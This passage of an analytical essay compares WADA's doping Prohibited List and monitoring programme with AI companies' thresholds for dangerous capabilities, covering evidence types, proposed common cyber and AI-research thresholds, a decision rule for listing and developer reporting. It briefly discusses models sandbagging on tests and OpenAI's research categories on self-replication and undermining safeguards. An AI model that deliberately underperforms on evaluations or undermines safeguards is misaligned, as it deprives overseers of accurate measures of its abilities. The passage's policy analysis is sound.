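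These numbers weaken the assumption that every banned drug works, but they don't show that the other drugs are useless. For narcotics, the evidence against a benefit came from eight cyclists, too few to rule out a small advantage. Diuretics are among the six classes that showed no benefit, but WADA bans them mainly because they mask other drugs. The S0 class consists of unapproved drugs, which are unlikely to have been tested in trials. Heuberger and Cohen also acknowledge that the Code requires only the potential to enhance performance.

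EPO is the hardest case. In a trial with trained cyclists, it raised their maximum oxygen uptake by about 5% but did not improve their results in a time trial or an uphill road race. If bans depended only on race results in trials like this one, cyclists could use EPO freely. Heuberger and Cohen themselves warn against extrapolating from that trial to elite athletes. Their more modest complaint, that researchers could run proper trials in many areas and had not, is harder to answer. They accept that ethics rules out some studies. They also think fewer athletes would be tempted by a drug if anti-doping bodies told them it didn't work.

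Bezuglov, Talibov and colleagues (2021), in *The Inclusion in WADA Prohibited List Is Not Always Supported*, reviewed the literature on four recent additions: meldonium, trimetazidine, xenon and cobalt. Two of them illustrate the problem Rabin described. Trimetazidine, a heart drug, helped patients with diseased leg arteries walk further, and cobalt stimulated red blood cell production in patients with anaemia. Heuberger and Cohen found no evidence that either improves the performance of healthy people.

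Rabin argued that no decision can satisfy everyone, and that expert judgement based on scientific facts, comments and reports from the field is the best process available. That seems right for new drugs, since WADA would otherwise have to allow a drug for the years it takes to study it. His argument is weaker for entries that have been on the List for decades without anyone running a trial.

### The cannabis review

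WADA set out its reasoning most fully when it reviewed cannabis, which it bans only in competition. In 2021 the American sprinter Sha'Carri Richardson won the 100 metres at the US Olympic trials, tested positive for cannabis, served a one-month ban and did not go to the Tokyo Olympics, NBC Sports reported. Three national anti-doping organisations and one sports federation asked WADA to take cannabis off the List, and two others asked for a review.

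The list expert group began work in September 2021. One subgroup studied performance and another studied health, and four outside specialists checked that neither had missed anything important. The group's chair also consulted WADA's ethics advisers and its Athlete Committee. WADA counted ten consultative meetings before the experts reached these conclusions in April 2022:

- There was compelling medical evidence that THC, the main psychoactive component of cannabis, endangers health, especially in young people.
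- Objective evidence did not support an improvement in physiological performance, although the experts could not exclude a benefit through effects on the mind.
- Using THC in competition violated the spirit of sport.

Cannabis stayed on the List. WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, acknowledged that the debate was not straightforward but said the experts' review did not support the requests for removal. In *Cannabis and sport* (2023), an editorial in the journal *Addiction*, members of the expert group later called perspectives on the performance question "mixed", according to Marijuana Moment's *World Anti-Doping Agency Experts Say Marijuana Use Violates The 'Spirit Of Sport'*.

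WADA admitted that robust studies of performance were lacking and explained why they would be hard to run. Volunteers would have to take a drug that is illegal in most countries, and they would know from its effects that they had not taken a placebo. A laboratory can't easily recreate the stress of competition, and elite athletes are unlikely to volunteer.

*Cannabis Is Not Doping* (2023) opposes the listing. It argues that cannabis neither improves nor worsens performance, that researchers have overestimated its health risks for athletes, and that the spirit-of-sport criterion allows moral policing. The last point has some force, because the two criteria that kept cannabis on the List, health risk and the spirit of sport, overlap. Health is one of the values that make up the spirit of sport, and the ethics advisers included it among their reasons, so the finding that cannabis is unhealthy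 counted towards both criteria. By that reasoning, many bad habits that don't affect results could qualify for the List.

WADA's handling of the penalties was more convincing, because it kept a doubtful entry but greatly reduced the harm to athletes who might be wrongly punished under it. In 2013 WADA raised the limit for THC in urine from 15 to 150 nanograms per millilitre, so that a positive test would mostly indicate heavy use or use close to an event. Positive tests fell from between 400 and 500 a year to fewer than 100 in 2021. Since 2021, athletes who show that they took cannabis out of competition, for reasons unrelated to sport, have received a ban of three months, or one month if they complete treatment, instead of the two or even four years they risked before.

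Some AI entries are also based on values. The European Union's ban on social scoring reflects a view of how governments and companies should treat people, which no trial could confirm or refute. An issuer can legitimately include such entries, but it should state the reason for each one. Otherwise critics will attack the evidence of danger even when danger was not the reason for the entry.

### What different kinds of evidence can show about AI

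An entry that does rest on danger needs evidence, and for AI there are four main kinds. The times in this table are rough.

| Evidence | Typical time | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Days | That a model can do a task under test conditions | The real task may be harder or messier |
| Expert estimates | Weeks | How likely informed people think a harm is, even if it has never happened | Often nobody can check them |
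| Controlled trials | Months | How much a model helps real people | They need many participants, and new models overtake them |
| Incidents | Unpredictable | That harm has occurred | They come too late to prevent it, and AI's part may be unclear |

Capability tests are the obvious place to start because an issuer can have results before a model's release. But *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that drew on more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, warns that research benchmarks don't capture the complexities of the real world. Even the best tests become less useful as models improve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) excluded one well-known set of hacking exercises because the strongest models already solved about 93% of them. It kept a virology test on which leading models scored around 52% and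 human experts about 22%. Such a score shows that a model knows a great deal about laboratory work, but not that a beginner could use the model to do any of it.

Only a controlled trial can measure how much a model helps people. Researchers give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare the results. RAND, a research institute, found in 2024 that access to the models of the time made no statistically significant difference to the quality of biological attack plans. In later trials by Anthropic, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory protocols as people without it, and people who used Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic had set its warning level at 2 in advance. Its testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

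Anterola and colleagues point out that these trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. If 10% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone and 20% can with a model's help, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six months after Opus 4, and Opus 4.6 less than three months after that. By the time a trial of this size was finished, the company would often have replaced the model being tested.

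Expert estimates are quicker and can cover attacks that nobody has attempted. In a Delphi study, for example, experts make separate estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise. But the answer depends heavily on the method. Anterola and colleagues estimated how often one advanced model could take over a company's network. A test on a simulated network gave 60%. Multiplying the estimated chances of success at each stage of an attack, taken from an earlier study of ransomware, gave 8.4%. They left the sevenfold gap as an open question. In cybersecurity, data from real attacks may eventually settle it, but there are almost no sophisticated biological attacks to learn from.

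Incidents are the most persuasive evidence of harm, but they are the worst evidence to wait for because the harm has already happened. Incident data is also incomplete. Americans reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2024, while one estimate puts worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Neither figure measures how much of the damage AI caused.

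An issuer should use different evidence for different decisions instead of always following the source it ranks highest. Capability tests should decide which items get a closer look, and trials and incidents should decide whether an entry stays. Until trials or incidents provide evidence, which in biology may take years, the issuer has to rely on expert estimates.

### An attempt at common thresholds

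The most detailed attempt so far to turn such evidence into thresholds that several companies could share is the July 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues. They want a common minimum, or floor, with one measurement procedure, so that outsiders can compare companies while any company remains free to be stricter. For misuse, they start from expected harm. For each type of attack:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

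They work this out with and without AI, add up the differences across all types of attack, and then adjust for how many people can use the model. A model that anyone can download gets twice the exposure of one available through a public service, and a model that stays inside the company gets almost none.

For cyberattacks, they applied this to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. They estimate that unrestricted public access to the model would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The $1 billion threshold comes from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, although the law counts damage from a single incident, not over a year. They describe their inputs as illustrative and leave out any benefit that defenders get from AI.

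The dollar figure is a poor guide to where to set a threshold. They calculate that a model that always failed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm, because most of it comes from phishing and simple malware. They accept that their proposed floor does not depend on this figure.

Under the common floor, a model triggers stronger safeguards if it can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network from start to finish, using a fixed set-up and a fixed limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). No model had done this before 2026. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI had a cyber threshold and added safeguards in response, while Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold. The common floor would have required stronger safeguards for both models.

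The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero, to keep one lucky run from deciding the matter. But with the proposal's method, the lower end is above zero whenever the model has succeeded at least once, so one success in ten attempts is enough. That may be acceptable, since a model that can't finish the attack won't finish it by luck. The number of attempts then matters far more than the interval. A model with a 5% chance of success would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time, but all of 50 attempts only about 8% of the time. The token budget matters too, because models were still improving as testers gave them more tokens.

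For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible floor. Three things are missing:

- a test that covers the whole process, that several companies have validated, and that the best models have not already mastered
- expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage, especially the stages where physical materials and hands-on skill hold attackers back
- a record of real attacks against which to check any estimate

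They say the floor should eventually apply when AI raises the estimated chance of a successful attack by more than a preset factor, such as two, and the gain comes from those difficult stages. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on some of the missing estimates.

Their third threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. They look for a common minimum in what the companies have promised, rather than estimating harm. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic's is double the normal rate, which they take to last a year. If the normal rate is r per year, five times that rate for m months adds 4r × m/12 beyond the trend, and double the rate for a year adds r. The two are equal when m is 3. They therefore propose a minimum threshold of progress at five times the trend for at least three months.

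They measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of it, 16 points above the company's best model of 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the past trend of about 16, so the model did not reach the floor. The measure involves no guesswork about harm, but it is slow, because a company will have made at least 15 months of normal progress in three months by the time it triggers. A company could also delay a release to keep its apparent rate down, so they suggest that outside auditors may have to look at unreleased models.

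Companies have acted before the evidence was complete. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as past its first threshold for biological and chemical weapons in 2025. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 while stating that it had no definitive evidence. Both decisions look sensible, but neither company has published a general rule for how much evidence is enough to act.

### A rule for listing under uncertainty

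A simple rule follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let q be the probability that the danger is real. Let B be the harm that a listing averts if it is, after subtracting what the restriction costs honest users in that case. Let C be the cost of the listing if the danger is not real, for example in lost research and useful products. Then:

expected gain from listing = q × B − (1 − q) × C

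The gain is positive, and the issuer should list the item, when

q > C / (B + C)

If B is 9 and C is 6, in any shared unit, the bar is 6/15, or 40%. If C is only 1, the bar is 1/10, or 10%. The same evidence can therefore justify a light restriction but not a heavy one. WADA in effect moved cannabis from the first case to the second when it raised the limit and shortened the bans.

How much a test result changes q depends on how good the test is. Suppose q is 20% before testing, and the test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A positive result raises q to 67%, which is above either bar. A negative result lowers it to about 5%. But if the testers did a poor job, or the model deliberately underperformed, the test might catch only half of the dangerous models. A negative result would then leave q at about 12%, still above the 10% bar. Under a light restriction, a model that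 passes a weak test should therefore stay on the list, which gives its developer a good reason to pay for a better test.

A shorter listing does less damage if it turns out to be wrong, but it also prevents less harm. Suppose a year's listing has a B of 9 and a C of 6. If both build up evenly over the year, a two-month listing has a B of 1.5 and a C of 1, and the bar is still 40%. The bar would fall to 10% only if those two months prevented all the harm that the year's listing would. A temporary listing therefore has a lower bar only when most of the danger comes early, for example because defenders need a few weeks to repair their systems.

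The rule is weakest for catastrophic risks, where people most want to use it. If a mistake could kill millions, B is so large that the probability required for listing falls almost to zero. With a B of 999 and a C of 1, the threshold is 0.1%, and no expert can reliably tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01% for an attack that has never happened. An issuer who applied the threshold literally would list almost anything that someone had worried about. A reasonable safeguard is to also require some specific evidence, such as a positive test that an independent team has repeated, or a serious but unsuccessful attempt to rule out the danger.

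Who chooses B and C also matters. A developer has an interest in exaggerating the burden of a listing (C), and an issuer who fears blame for a disaster will exaggerate the harm (B). Companies have mostly avoided saying how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve of the companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining this. An issuer should therefore publish a ratio of B to C for each type of entry before it has a particular model to judge. The ratio doesn't have to be exact. If B is between 5 and 20 times C, the bar is between 17% and 5%, and an item with a q of 30% belongs on the list anywhere in that range.

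## Monitoring unlisted items and removing listed ones

Some items don't meet the bar for listing but are too worrying to ignore. WADA puts such drugs on its monitoring programme, a published list of substances that laboratories test for but athletes may still take. WADA uses the programme to gather evidence before deciding whether to ban a drug, and to track its use after lifting a ban.

### How the monitoring programme works

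Article 4.5 of WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* sets out the procedure for monitoring substances that are not on the Prohibited List. After consulting signatories and governments, WADA publishes the names of the substances it wants to monitor. Using one of them is not a violation. Laboratories report each sample in which they detect a monitored substance and each case in which an athlete has declared taking one. At least once a year, WADA gives sports federations and national anti-doping organisations the totals for each sport, without any detail that could link a result to a particular sample.

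Athletes have little reason to hide their use of a monitored drug because it is not banned, so the monitoring totals are a better guide to its real use than positive tests are for a banned drug. When WADA adds a substance, the Code lets laboratories re-examine samples and data they have already analysed, so WADA may have past results for comparison from the start.

WADA can also monitor a substance that is already on the List, for example to see whether athletes combine low doses of several drugs or train on a drug banned only in competition. *The 2026 Monitoring Program* (WADA, 2025) covers fewer than twenty drugs and groups of drugs, some only under narrow conditions. For example, laboratories look for codeine only in competition samples, and for one group of hormone drugs only in female athletes under 18.

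### Tramadol, from monitoring to a ban

Athletes took tramadol, an opioid painkiller, to make hard exercise more bearable. In 2017 it was found in one of every 23 doping tests in cycling, according to *Tramadol is a performance-enhancing drug in highly trained cyclists* (Mauger, Thomas and colleagues, 2023). Other sports accounted for more than a third of the positive samples, but the drug was uncommon overall, appearing in 1.4% of 9,851 competition samples in one analysis cited in *Codeine and Tramadol Use in Athletes*. Cycling banned tramadol in competition in 2019, while WADA continued to monitor it.

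WADA lacked good evidence that tramadol improved performance, because three earlier trials had given mixed results. It funded more research, including a trial by Mauger and colleagues. They gave 27 highly trained cyclists 100 milligrams of tramadol on one visit and a placebo that tasted the same on another, in random order. On each visit, the cyclists rode for 30 minutes at a hard fixed pace and then raced 25 miles against the clock. After the researchers excluded two outliers, the remaining 25 riders were on average 50 seconds (1.3%) faster on tramadol, and 19 of them were faster with it. The confidence interval ran from 12 to 89 seconds, so the true benefit could be small. Seventeen of the 25 guessed correctly which drink had contained the drug, which would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, so some may have tried harder because they knew they had taken it.

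On 23 September 2022 WADA's Executive Committee approved a ban on tramadol in competition from 1 January 2024, giving athletes and doctors an extra year to adapt. WADA (2023) explained that monitoring had shown significant use, that the drug carried a risk of dependence and overdose, and that research had confirmed its potential to enhance performance. The journal article on the trial appeared ten months after the decision.

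The coverage delay is the time from the first evidence that an item is dangerous to the day its restriction takes effect. Counting from the 2017 samples, the delay for tramadol was at least six years, or about two in cycling. WADA could probably have acted sooner, because the Code required only a potential to enhance performance and doctors already knew that tramadol was addictive. The monitoring programme had quickly established how many cyclists took the drug, but sample counts could not show how it affected their performance. That required a trial, which began only in 2020.

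Since 2025, WADA has monitored tramadol outside competition, where athletes may still use it, according to *Annual Banned-Substance Review 18th Edition*.

### Weight-loss drugs

Counting samples may not settle the question for semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro) either. WADA began monitoring semaglutide in 2024 (Baxley, 2025, *Ozempic On WADA's Monitoring List For 2025*). According to WADA's notes on the 2026 List, the monitoring includes tirzepatide, and WADA has kept both drugs on the programme for 2027.

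Losing weight can help athletes in sports such as cycling, and Granfondo Daily News' *Should a jab designed for diabetics be treated the same as EPO?* (2026) puts this benefit at the centre of the debate. But the drugs also reduce lean body mass, and the *Annual Banned-Substance Review* notes that athletes could offset this with anabolic agents. The advantage would then come from the combination, and WADA would need to know how often the same athlete took both, which it could not learn from separate totals for each drug.

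A positive sample also doesn't show whether the athlete has diabetes, wanted to be healthier or wanted to climb faster. Olivier Rabin of WADA said the agency needed enough data before deciding, which could take until the end of 2026 or into 2027, according to Calf Kicker's *WADA Is Investigating If Athletes Are Using GLP-1s For Competitive Advantages*. If WADA keeps to its usual calendar, a decision in September 2027 would apply from January 2028, about half a year before the Los Angeles Olympics.

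### Two stimulants that came off the List

In 2004 WADA lifted the bans on caffeine and pseudoephedrine and monitored both instead. It banned pseudoephedrine again in 2010 but still does not limit caffeine.

The old caffeine rule, which the International Olympic Committee introduced in the 1980s, treated more than 12 micrograms per millilitre of urine as doping. That corresponds to about 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, more than triple the intake that improves performance, according to the *International society of sports nutrition position stand*. An athlete weighing 70 kilograms could drink about seven cups of coffee and stay within the rule. A lower limit would have caught people who just drank a lot of coffee, and it would have caught them unevenly because bodies process caffeine at very different rates. WADA gave the risk of punishing ordinary consumption as one reason for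 removing caffeine from the list, according to *The effects of caffeine, nicotine, ethanol, and tetrahydrocannabinol on exercise performance*.

Removing the ban on caffeine had little effect on its use. Aguilar-Navarro, Muñoz and colleagues (2019), in *Urine Caffeine Concentration in Doping Control Samples from 2004 to 2015*, analysed 7,488 samples from competitions in Spain. The share containing detectable caffeine rose from about 70% in 2004 to 76% in 2015, but the share above the old limit fell from 0.79% to 0.60%.

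Their data also show a flaw in WADA's monitoring, which counts only samples above 6 micrograms, although doses that improve performance typically produce between 2 and 5. In the Spanish samples, WADA's measure would have fallen from 5.9% to 4.8% while athletes were using slightly more caffeine. Outsiders can't check the worldwide trend in this measure because WADA does not publish the figures.

Monitoring from 2004 to 2009 showed a sustained increase in pseudoephedrine, with high concentrations in a number of sports and regions. WADA gave this as its main reason for the new ban, and added that studies had shown an effect on performance above certain doses. *Effects of pseudoephedrine on parameters affecting exercise performance* (Gheorghiev, Hosseini and colleagues, 2018) found the second reason weak. The only supporting study from 2004 to 2009 that WADA cited timed six university runners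 over 1,500 metres. They ran 2.1% faster on the drug, but none came within half a minute of the later Olympic qualifying time. Gheorghiev and colleagues pooled the trials available by 2018 and found a trivial effect on race times. Only three of the seven high-dose trials showed any benefit.

WADA may treat heavy use by elite athletes as partial evidence that a drug works. That inference is risky, because athletes also take many things that don't work. The pattern of pseudoephedrine use was better evidence that athletes intended to enhance their performance. Some increase in use was inevitable once they could treat a cold without fear of a ban, but colds don't explain very high concentrations that cluster in certain sports.

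WADA set the new pseudoephedrine limit at 150 micrograms per millilitre and applied it only in competition. A normal dose taken within 24 hours of an event can exceed the limit, but athletes who stop taking normal doses a day beforehand should stay below it. Some anti-doping researchers also supported the ban because the body turns a little pseudoephedrine into cathine, a stimulant that was still on the List. While pseudoephedrine was permitted, an athlete who had taken cathine could blame a cold remedy.

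WADA bans pseudoephedrine and permits caffeine, although the evidence that caffeine improves performance is stronger, so the performance criterion can't explain the difference. The effect of a ban on ordinary use explains it better. No caffeine limit can separate athletes who want an advantage from those who have coffee with breakfast, while a limit on pseudoephedrine separates abuse from treatment reasonably well.

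### Why removal is harder than addition

The Code has no separate test for removal, and its article on the List sets no expiry date for entries. In practice, WADA adds a drug when monitoring shows use that ordinary medicine doesn't explain and there is some evidence of an effect or a danger. The cases of the two stimulants suggest that WADA can remove an entry that mostly burdens honest athletes if it keeps monitoring the drug and is willing to ban it again.

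Removals are still hard to justify, because a ban makes it harder to collect the evidence that could show it was a mistake. Athletes who use a banned drug conceal it, and researchers struggle to get permission to test it on healthy people, as WADA found when it reviewed cannabis. Anyone who proposes removal must then rely on old studies. A committee is also more likely to be blamed for removing a drug that athletes then abuse than for keeping a needless ban, because the athletes harmed by the ban are scattered and may look like cheats.

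Some reluctance is reasonable, because every change forces people to learn new rules. The rule for listing under uncertainty can allow for this. Let S be the cost of making any change, and keep q (the probability of danger), B (the harm averted) and C (the cost of a needless listing) as before. The issuer should then:

- add an unlisted item when q > (C + S) / (B + C)
- remove a listed item when q < (C − S) / (B + C)

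If B is 9, C is 6 and S is 1, the issuer should add an item when q is above 47% and remove one when q is below 33%. Between those figures it should leave the item's status unchanged, which also keeps items from going on and off the list as estimates fluctuate. This reluctance to change the list applies equally to additions and removals, so it doesn't justify making removal harder than addition. An issuer can correct for the missing evidence by stating, when it lists an item, which findings would lead to its removal, and by funding the studies that could produce them.

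### Categories that AI companies act on and categories they study

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar two-level arrangement. The three areas in which it sets thresholds are its Tracked Categories. To become one, an ability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the ability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the ability closely.
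- **Severe:** the harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm in this way without frontier AI, using the tools of 2021, for example.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

OpenAI studies five other worrying abilities as Research Categories: working for long periods without direction, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. The company promises to work out how each could cause harm, develop tests, and share summaries with the public where feasible. Some of these categories could already affect decisions. For instance, if a model may be sandbagging, the framework suggests relying on a cautious upper estimate of its ability instead of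 its test score.

The Research Categories resemble WADA's monitoring programme in that OpenAI publishes their names and may later promote them. But OpenAI has set no date for the summaries, and no outside body collects the results.

In its 2025 revision, OpenAI split the older model autonomy category into three parts. It tracked AI self-improvement and moved the other two parts to research. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons from tracking to research, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and the company could not study the danger fully.

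OpenAI removed persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour, from its tracked categories and did not make it a Research Category. It said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It would instead rely on usage rules against political manipulation and on investigations of misuse. Recent models had by then reached "medium" on persuasion, one level below High, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted many of the changes but not this one, noting that persuasion had not even become a Research Category.

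That objection seems right. OpenAI had a good argument that tests before release are a poor way to catch influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model afterwards. But that is a reason to monitor persuasion differently, and the Research Categories exist for abilities that a company can't yet measure well. OpenAI also had not shown that persuasion was harmless. It had decided that the framework was for sudden, enormous harms, whereas damage to elections or public trust may build up gradually.

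The topic returned in 2026 because the EU's Code of Practice required it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "harmful manipulation", including election interference. It sets capability tiers for the other three risks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. Manipulation is absent from the company's other list, the Preparedness Framework. The categories may change again when OpenAI finishes the rewrite of that framework, which was under way in August.

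G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, plans to add categories when it reviews its framework. Developers and critics can prepare for them only if the company publishes the candidate categories.

### When a capability should come off the list

Effective safeguards are usually a bad reason to remove an entry, though they are the most tempting one. If a company's filters reliably stop users from getting help with a weapon, removing the entry would end the company's obligation to keep the filters that make the danger low. Similarly, laboratories can detect EPO, but that is not a reason to let athletes use it. Good safeguards justify letting a company release the model on condition that it maintains them. Removal makes more sense when defences outside the company have improved. If software makers fixed flaws so fast that a model's attacks rarely worked, the ability would be less dangerous no matter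 who had it.

The best reason to remove an entry is evidence that the ability is harmless, but that evidence is hard to get when the possible harm is a rare disaster. Suppose that a listed ability, if companies released it freely, would cause a major attack once every ten years on average. A year of free release would still have about a 90% chance of passing without an attack, so a year without one would lower a q of 30% only to about 28%. Frequent harms are easier to rule out. If experts predicted thousands of extra frauds a year and investigators looked for them and found none, the issuer could remove the entry with some confidence.

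Companies are likely to push hardest to remove a capability from the list when models that anyone can download already have it. Their argument has some merit, because attackers can use those models, so restricting commercial ones mainly inconveniences honest users. A security team that can't get help from the best commercial model may end up worse equipped than the attackers it defends against.

But if this were enough to remove an entry, one developer could cancel a restriction for the whole industry by breaking it. A company behind its rivals might even benefit, because it would no longer have to spend money on safeguards, though neither would they. WADA's decision on caffeine was different, because caffeine was in coffee long before anyone banned it, and nobody had spread it in defiance of the List. The downloadable models may also be weaker or harder to run than the commercial ones, so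 removing the restriction could still give many people a more dangerous tool than they had.

One criterion in OpenAI's framework is that a harm from frontier AI be "net new" compared with earlier tools, such as those available in 2021, so a rival's later release of a dangerous model does not stop the harm from counting as new. That is a good rule, and an AI list could use the date of each listing in the same way. However, the framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

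The public announcement is valuable, but the last condition is weak, because if the other developer has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective. OpenAI also makes all these judgements itself. An outside issuer could allow a similar adjustment but keep the entry on the list, so that the developer that released the model would still face a penalty and more capable models would still need full safeguards. It could also relax the rules first for users with a proven defensive purpose, since the restriction burdens them most.

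### What developers would have to report

An AI monitoring programme could follow Article 4.5 in publishing the monitored abilities and attaching no penalty to having one. If a report could lead to a fine, developers would have a reason to test less. The data would have to come from the developers themselves instead of from laboratories:

| Information from the developer | Reason for collecting it |
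|---|---|
| Test scores for each new model, including models that only its own staff use | To show a rising ability before it reaches a threshold |
| The tools, number of attempts and computing budget behind each score | To make scores comparable between companies |
| The number of requests that its safeguards flagged for the monitored ability, and the total number of requests | To show how often people try to use the ability |
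| Cases in which the ability contributed to harm | To show whether attempts succeed |
| New scores for older models when a better test becomes available | To build up a history, as laboratories do by re-examining old samples |

The scores should be numbers, because reporting only that a model was "below the threshold" would repeat WADA's mistake with caffeine and hide a rise at the levels that matter. The last item would also require developers to keep old models working for some years.

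Anonymity would be much harder than in sport, where a total can cover thousands of athletes. If three companies reported their scores and the issuer published the average, any two of them could combine their figures to work out the third's. Companies often publish test scores under their own names, so the issuer could name them too. It should be more careful with counts of flagged requests. A company that searches hard for misuse will find more of it, so a public ranking would make the most diligent company look the most dangerous. The issuer could keep each company's count confidential and publish only the overall trend.

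The issuer would also have to check the reports. For example, it could pick a few models each year, without warning, and rerun the tests itself. If its scores were much higher than the developer's, it could discount that developer's other reports and require outside testing.

Each monitored ability needs a date by which the issuer must list it, drop it or publish a reason to keep monitoring it. WADA has monitored caffeine for more than twenty years without harming athletes, but an AI ability could become dangerous within a few model releases. Without a deadline, an issuer could keep collecting data on it long after it had enough to decide.

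## Running a scheduled revision

WADA decides what to do about monitored drugs and all other proposed changes to the List in a revision that follows nearly the same calendar each year. WADA's science director, Olivier Rabin, described that calendar month by month in *An explanation of how the World Anti-Doping Agency decides which substances*. The steps were still in almost the same order in WADA's release on the 2026 List, which World Rugby reproduced.

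### WADA's year

The list expert group, which drafts the changes, first meets in January, just after the new edition takes effect. It reviews problems that sports bodies have already reported with that edition and anything else that has come up in recent weeks. It then chooses the questions to examine more closely in April, leaving time to invite outside specialists. In past years these specialists have briefed the group on cannabis, stem cells and pain management.

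In April the group meets for two days, reviews the monitoring programme and drafts next year's List. WADA sends the draft to governments, sports federations, national anti-doping organisations and laboratories, and takes comments until the end of July. Its science department compiles the comments, and in late August the experts meet for another two days to decide which comments warrant changes to the draft.

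The draft then goes to the Health, Medical and Research Committee, a separate panel that can change it before recommending a final version to WADA's Executive Committee. The Executive Committee approves the List in September, and WADA must publish it by 1 October so that it can take effect on 1 January. WADA published the 2026 edition on 24 September 2025, according to UK Anti-Doping's *The 2026 Prohibited List* (2025).

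Each step prevents a different kind of mistake, and some take much longer than others:

| Step | What it guards against | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| January meeting | A fault in the new edition that nobody notices until the next one | About three months, including preparation for April |
| April draft | Commenters who each argue about a different proposal | Two days |
| Consultation | Entries that make no sense in some sport or country | Three months |
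| August meeting | Comments that WADA collects but nobody weighs | About a month, including compiling them |
| Health, Medical and Research Committee | Blind spots that the drafters share | About two weeks |
| Executive Committee | Experts who impose costs without answering to anyone | One meeting |
| Notice period | Athletes who break a rule they had no chance to read | Three months |

The April and August meetings take four days in total, while consultation and notice take six months. An issuer that wants to work much faster has to give other people less time to comment or prepare, because longer or more frequent expert meetings would save very little.

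Under this calendar, the delay before a ban also depends heavily on when the evidence arrives. If convincing evidence about a drug reaches WADA in March, the drug can go into the April draft and the ban can start nine months later. If the evidence arrives in May, the draft has already gone out. WADA could add the drug at the August meeting, but the sports bodies would not have commented on it. If WADA waits for the next April draft, the ban starts twenty months after the evidence arrived.

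### The experts and the comments they read

Rabin said in 2016 that WADA received more than 100 comments a year, which filled 40 to 50 pages. That is few enough for the experts to read all of them. Some come from single organisations and others from groups such as the Council of Europe, whose member states can also comment separately. Stakeholders used to ask WADA to drop a substance just because they didn't find the entry useful, so WADA began asking for references to medical literature or testimony from the field. National agencies also pass on what they hear. The US agency, USADA, takes suggestions by email all year, according to its *Athlete Advisory*, and takes part in WADA's consultation. The expert group also gathers information from police forces and drug companies.

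The group needs sports doctors, who know what physicians prescribe to athletes, as well as toxicologists, pharmacologists, pharmacists, physiologists and laboratory specialists. It needs this range of expertise partly because the List has to serve as a legal, scientific and educational document. Rabin gave the example of describing a steroid as a "cholesterol based molecule". Athletes would find that easier to read than the chemical name, but it would ban cholesterol and every steroid the body makes. When he presents the List to the Executive Committee, athletes regularly tell him that parts of it are hard to understand.

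WADA's Executive Committee approves the members of the Health, Medical and Research Committee, who are nominated by sports bodies and other stakeholders and serve renewable three-year terms. The committee's chair, WADA's president and its director general then choose the list expert group, partly from people they know in the field and partly from volunteers. WADA (2024) publishes a table of its committees with each member's country and nominating body.

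The two panels are less independent than they look, because the chair of the reviewing committee helps pick the people who write the draft. A chair who helped choose the drafters may be reluctant to overrule them. The issuer of an AI list could easily avoid this by having someone else appoint the drafters.

### Why a new List appears even when little has changed

The Code requires WADA to publish a List at least once a year, even if there is little to change. The 2026 edition added one new section, which bans the use of carbon monoxide except for diagnosis. It also extended the ban on cell doping to parts of cells, such as mitochondria, and changed the permitted dosing intervals for the asthma drug salmeterol. Most of the other changes were examples and clarifications. The Executive Committee approved the 2027 edition on 10 September 2026 with limited changes, according to Xinhua's *WADA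 tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026).

Reissuing the list every year, even when little has changed, lets athletes tell from the year on the cover whether a copy is current. It also gives national agencies a fixed time to run their information campaigns. UK Anti-Doping tells athletes to use the last months of the year to read the changes, check their medicines and apply for a medical exemption if they need one. If WADA published a new edition only when it made important changes, people would get out of the habit of checking.

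The deadline matters for the experts too. Rabin admitted that it is human nature to put off a decision, and said that WADA tries not to. An annual edition doesn't prevent delay, as the long monitoring of tramadol shows, but it forces the group to revisit the decision every year.

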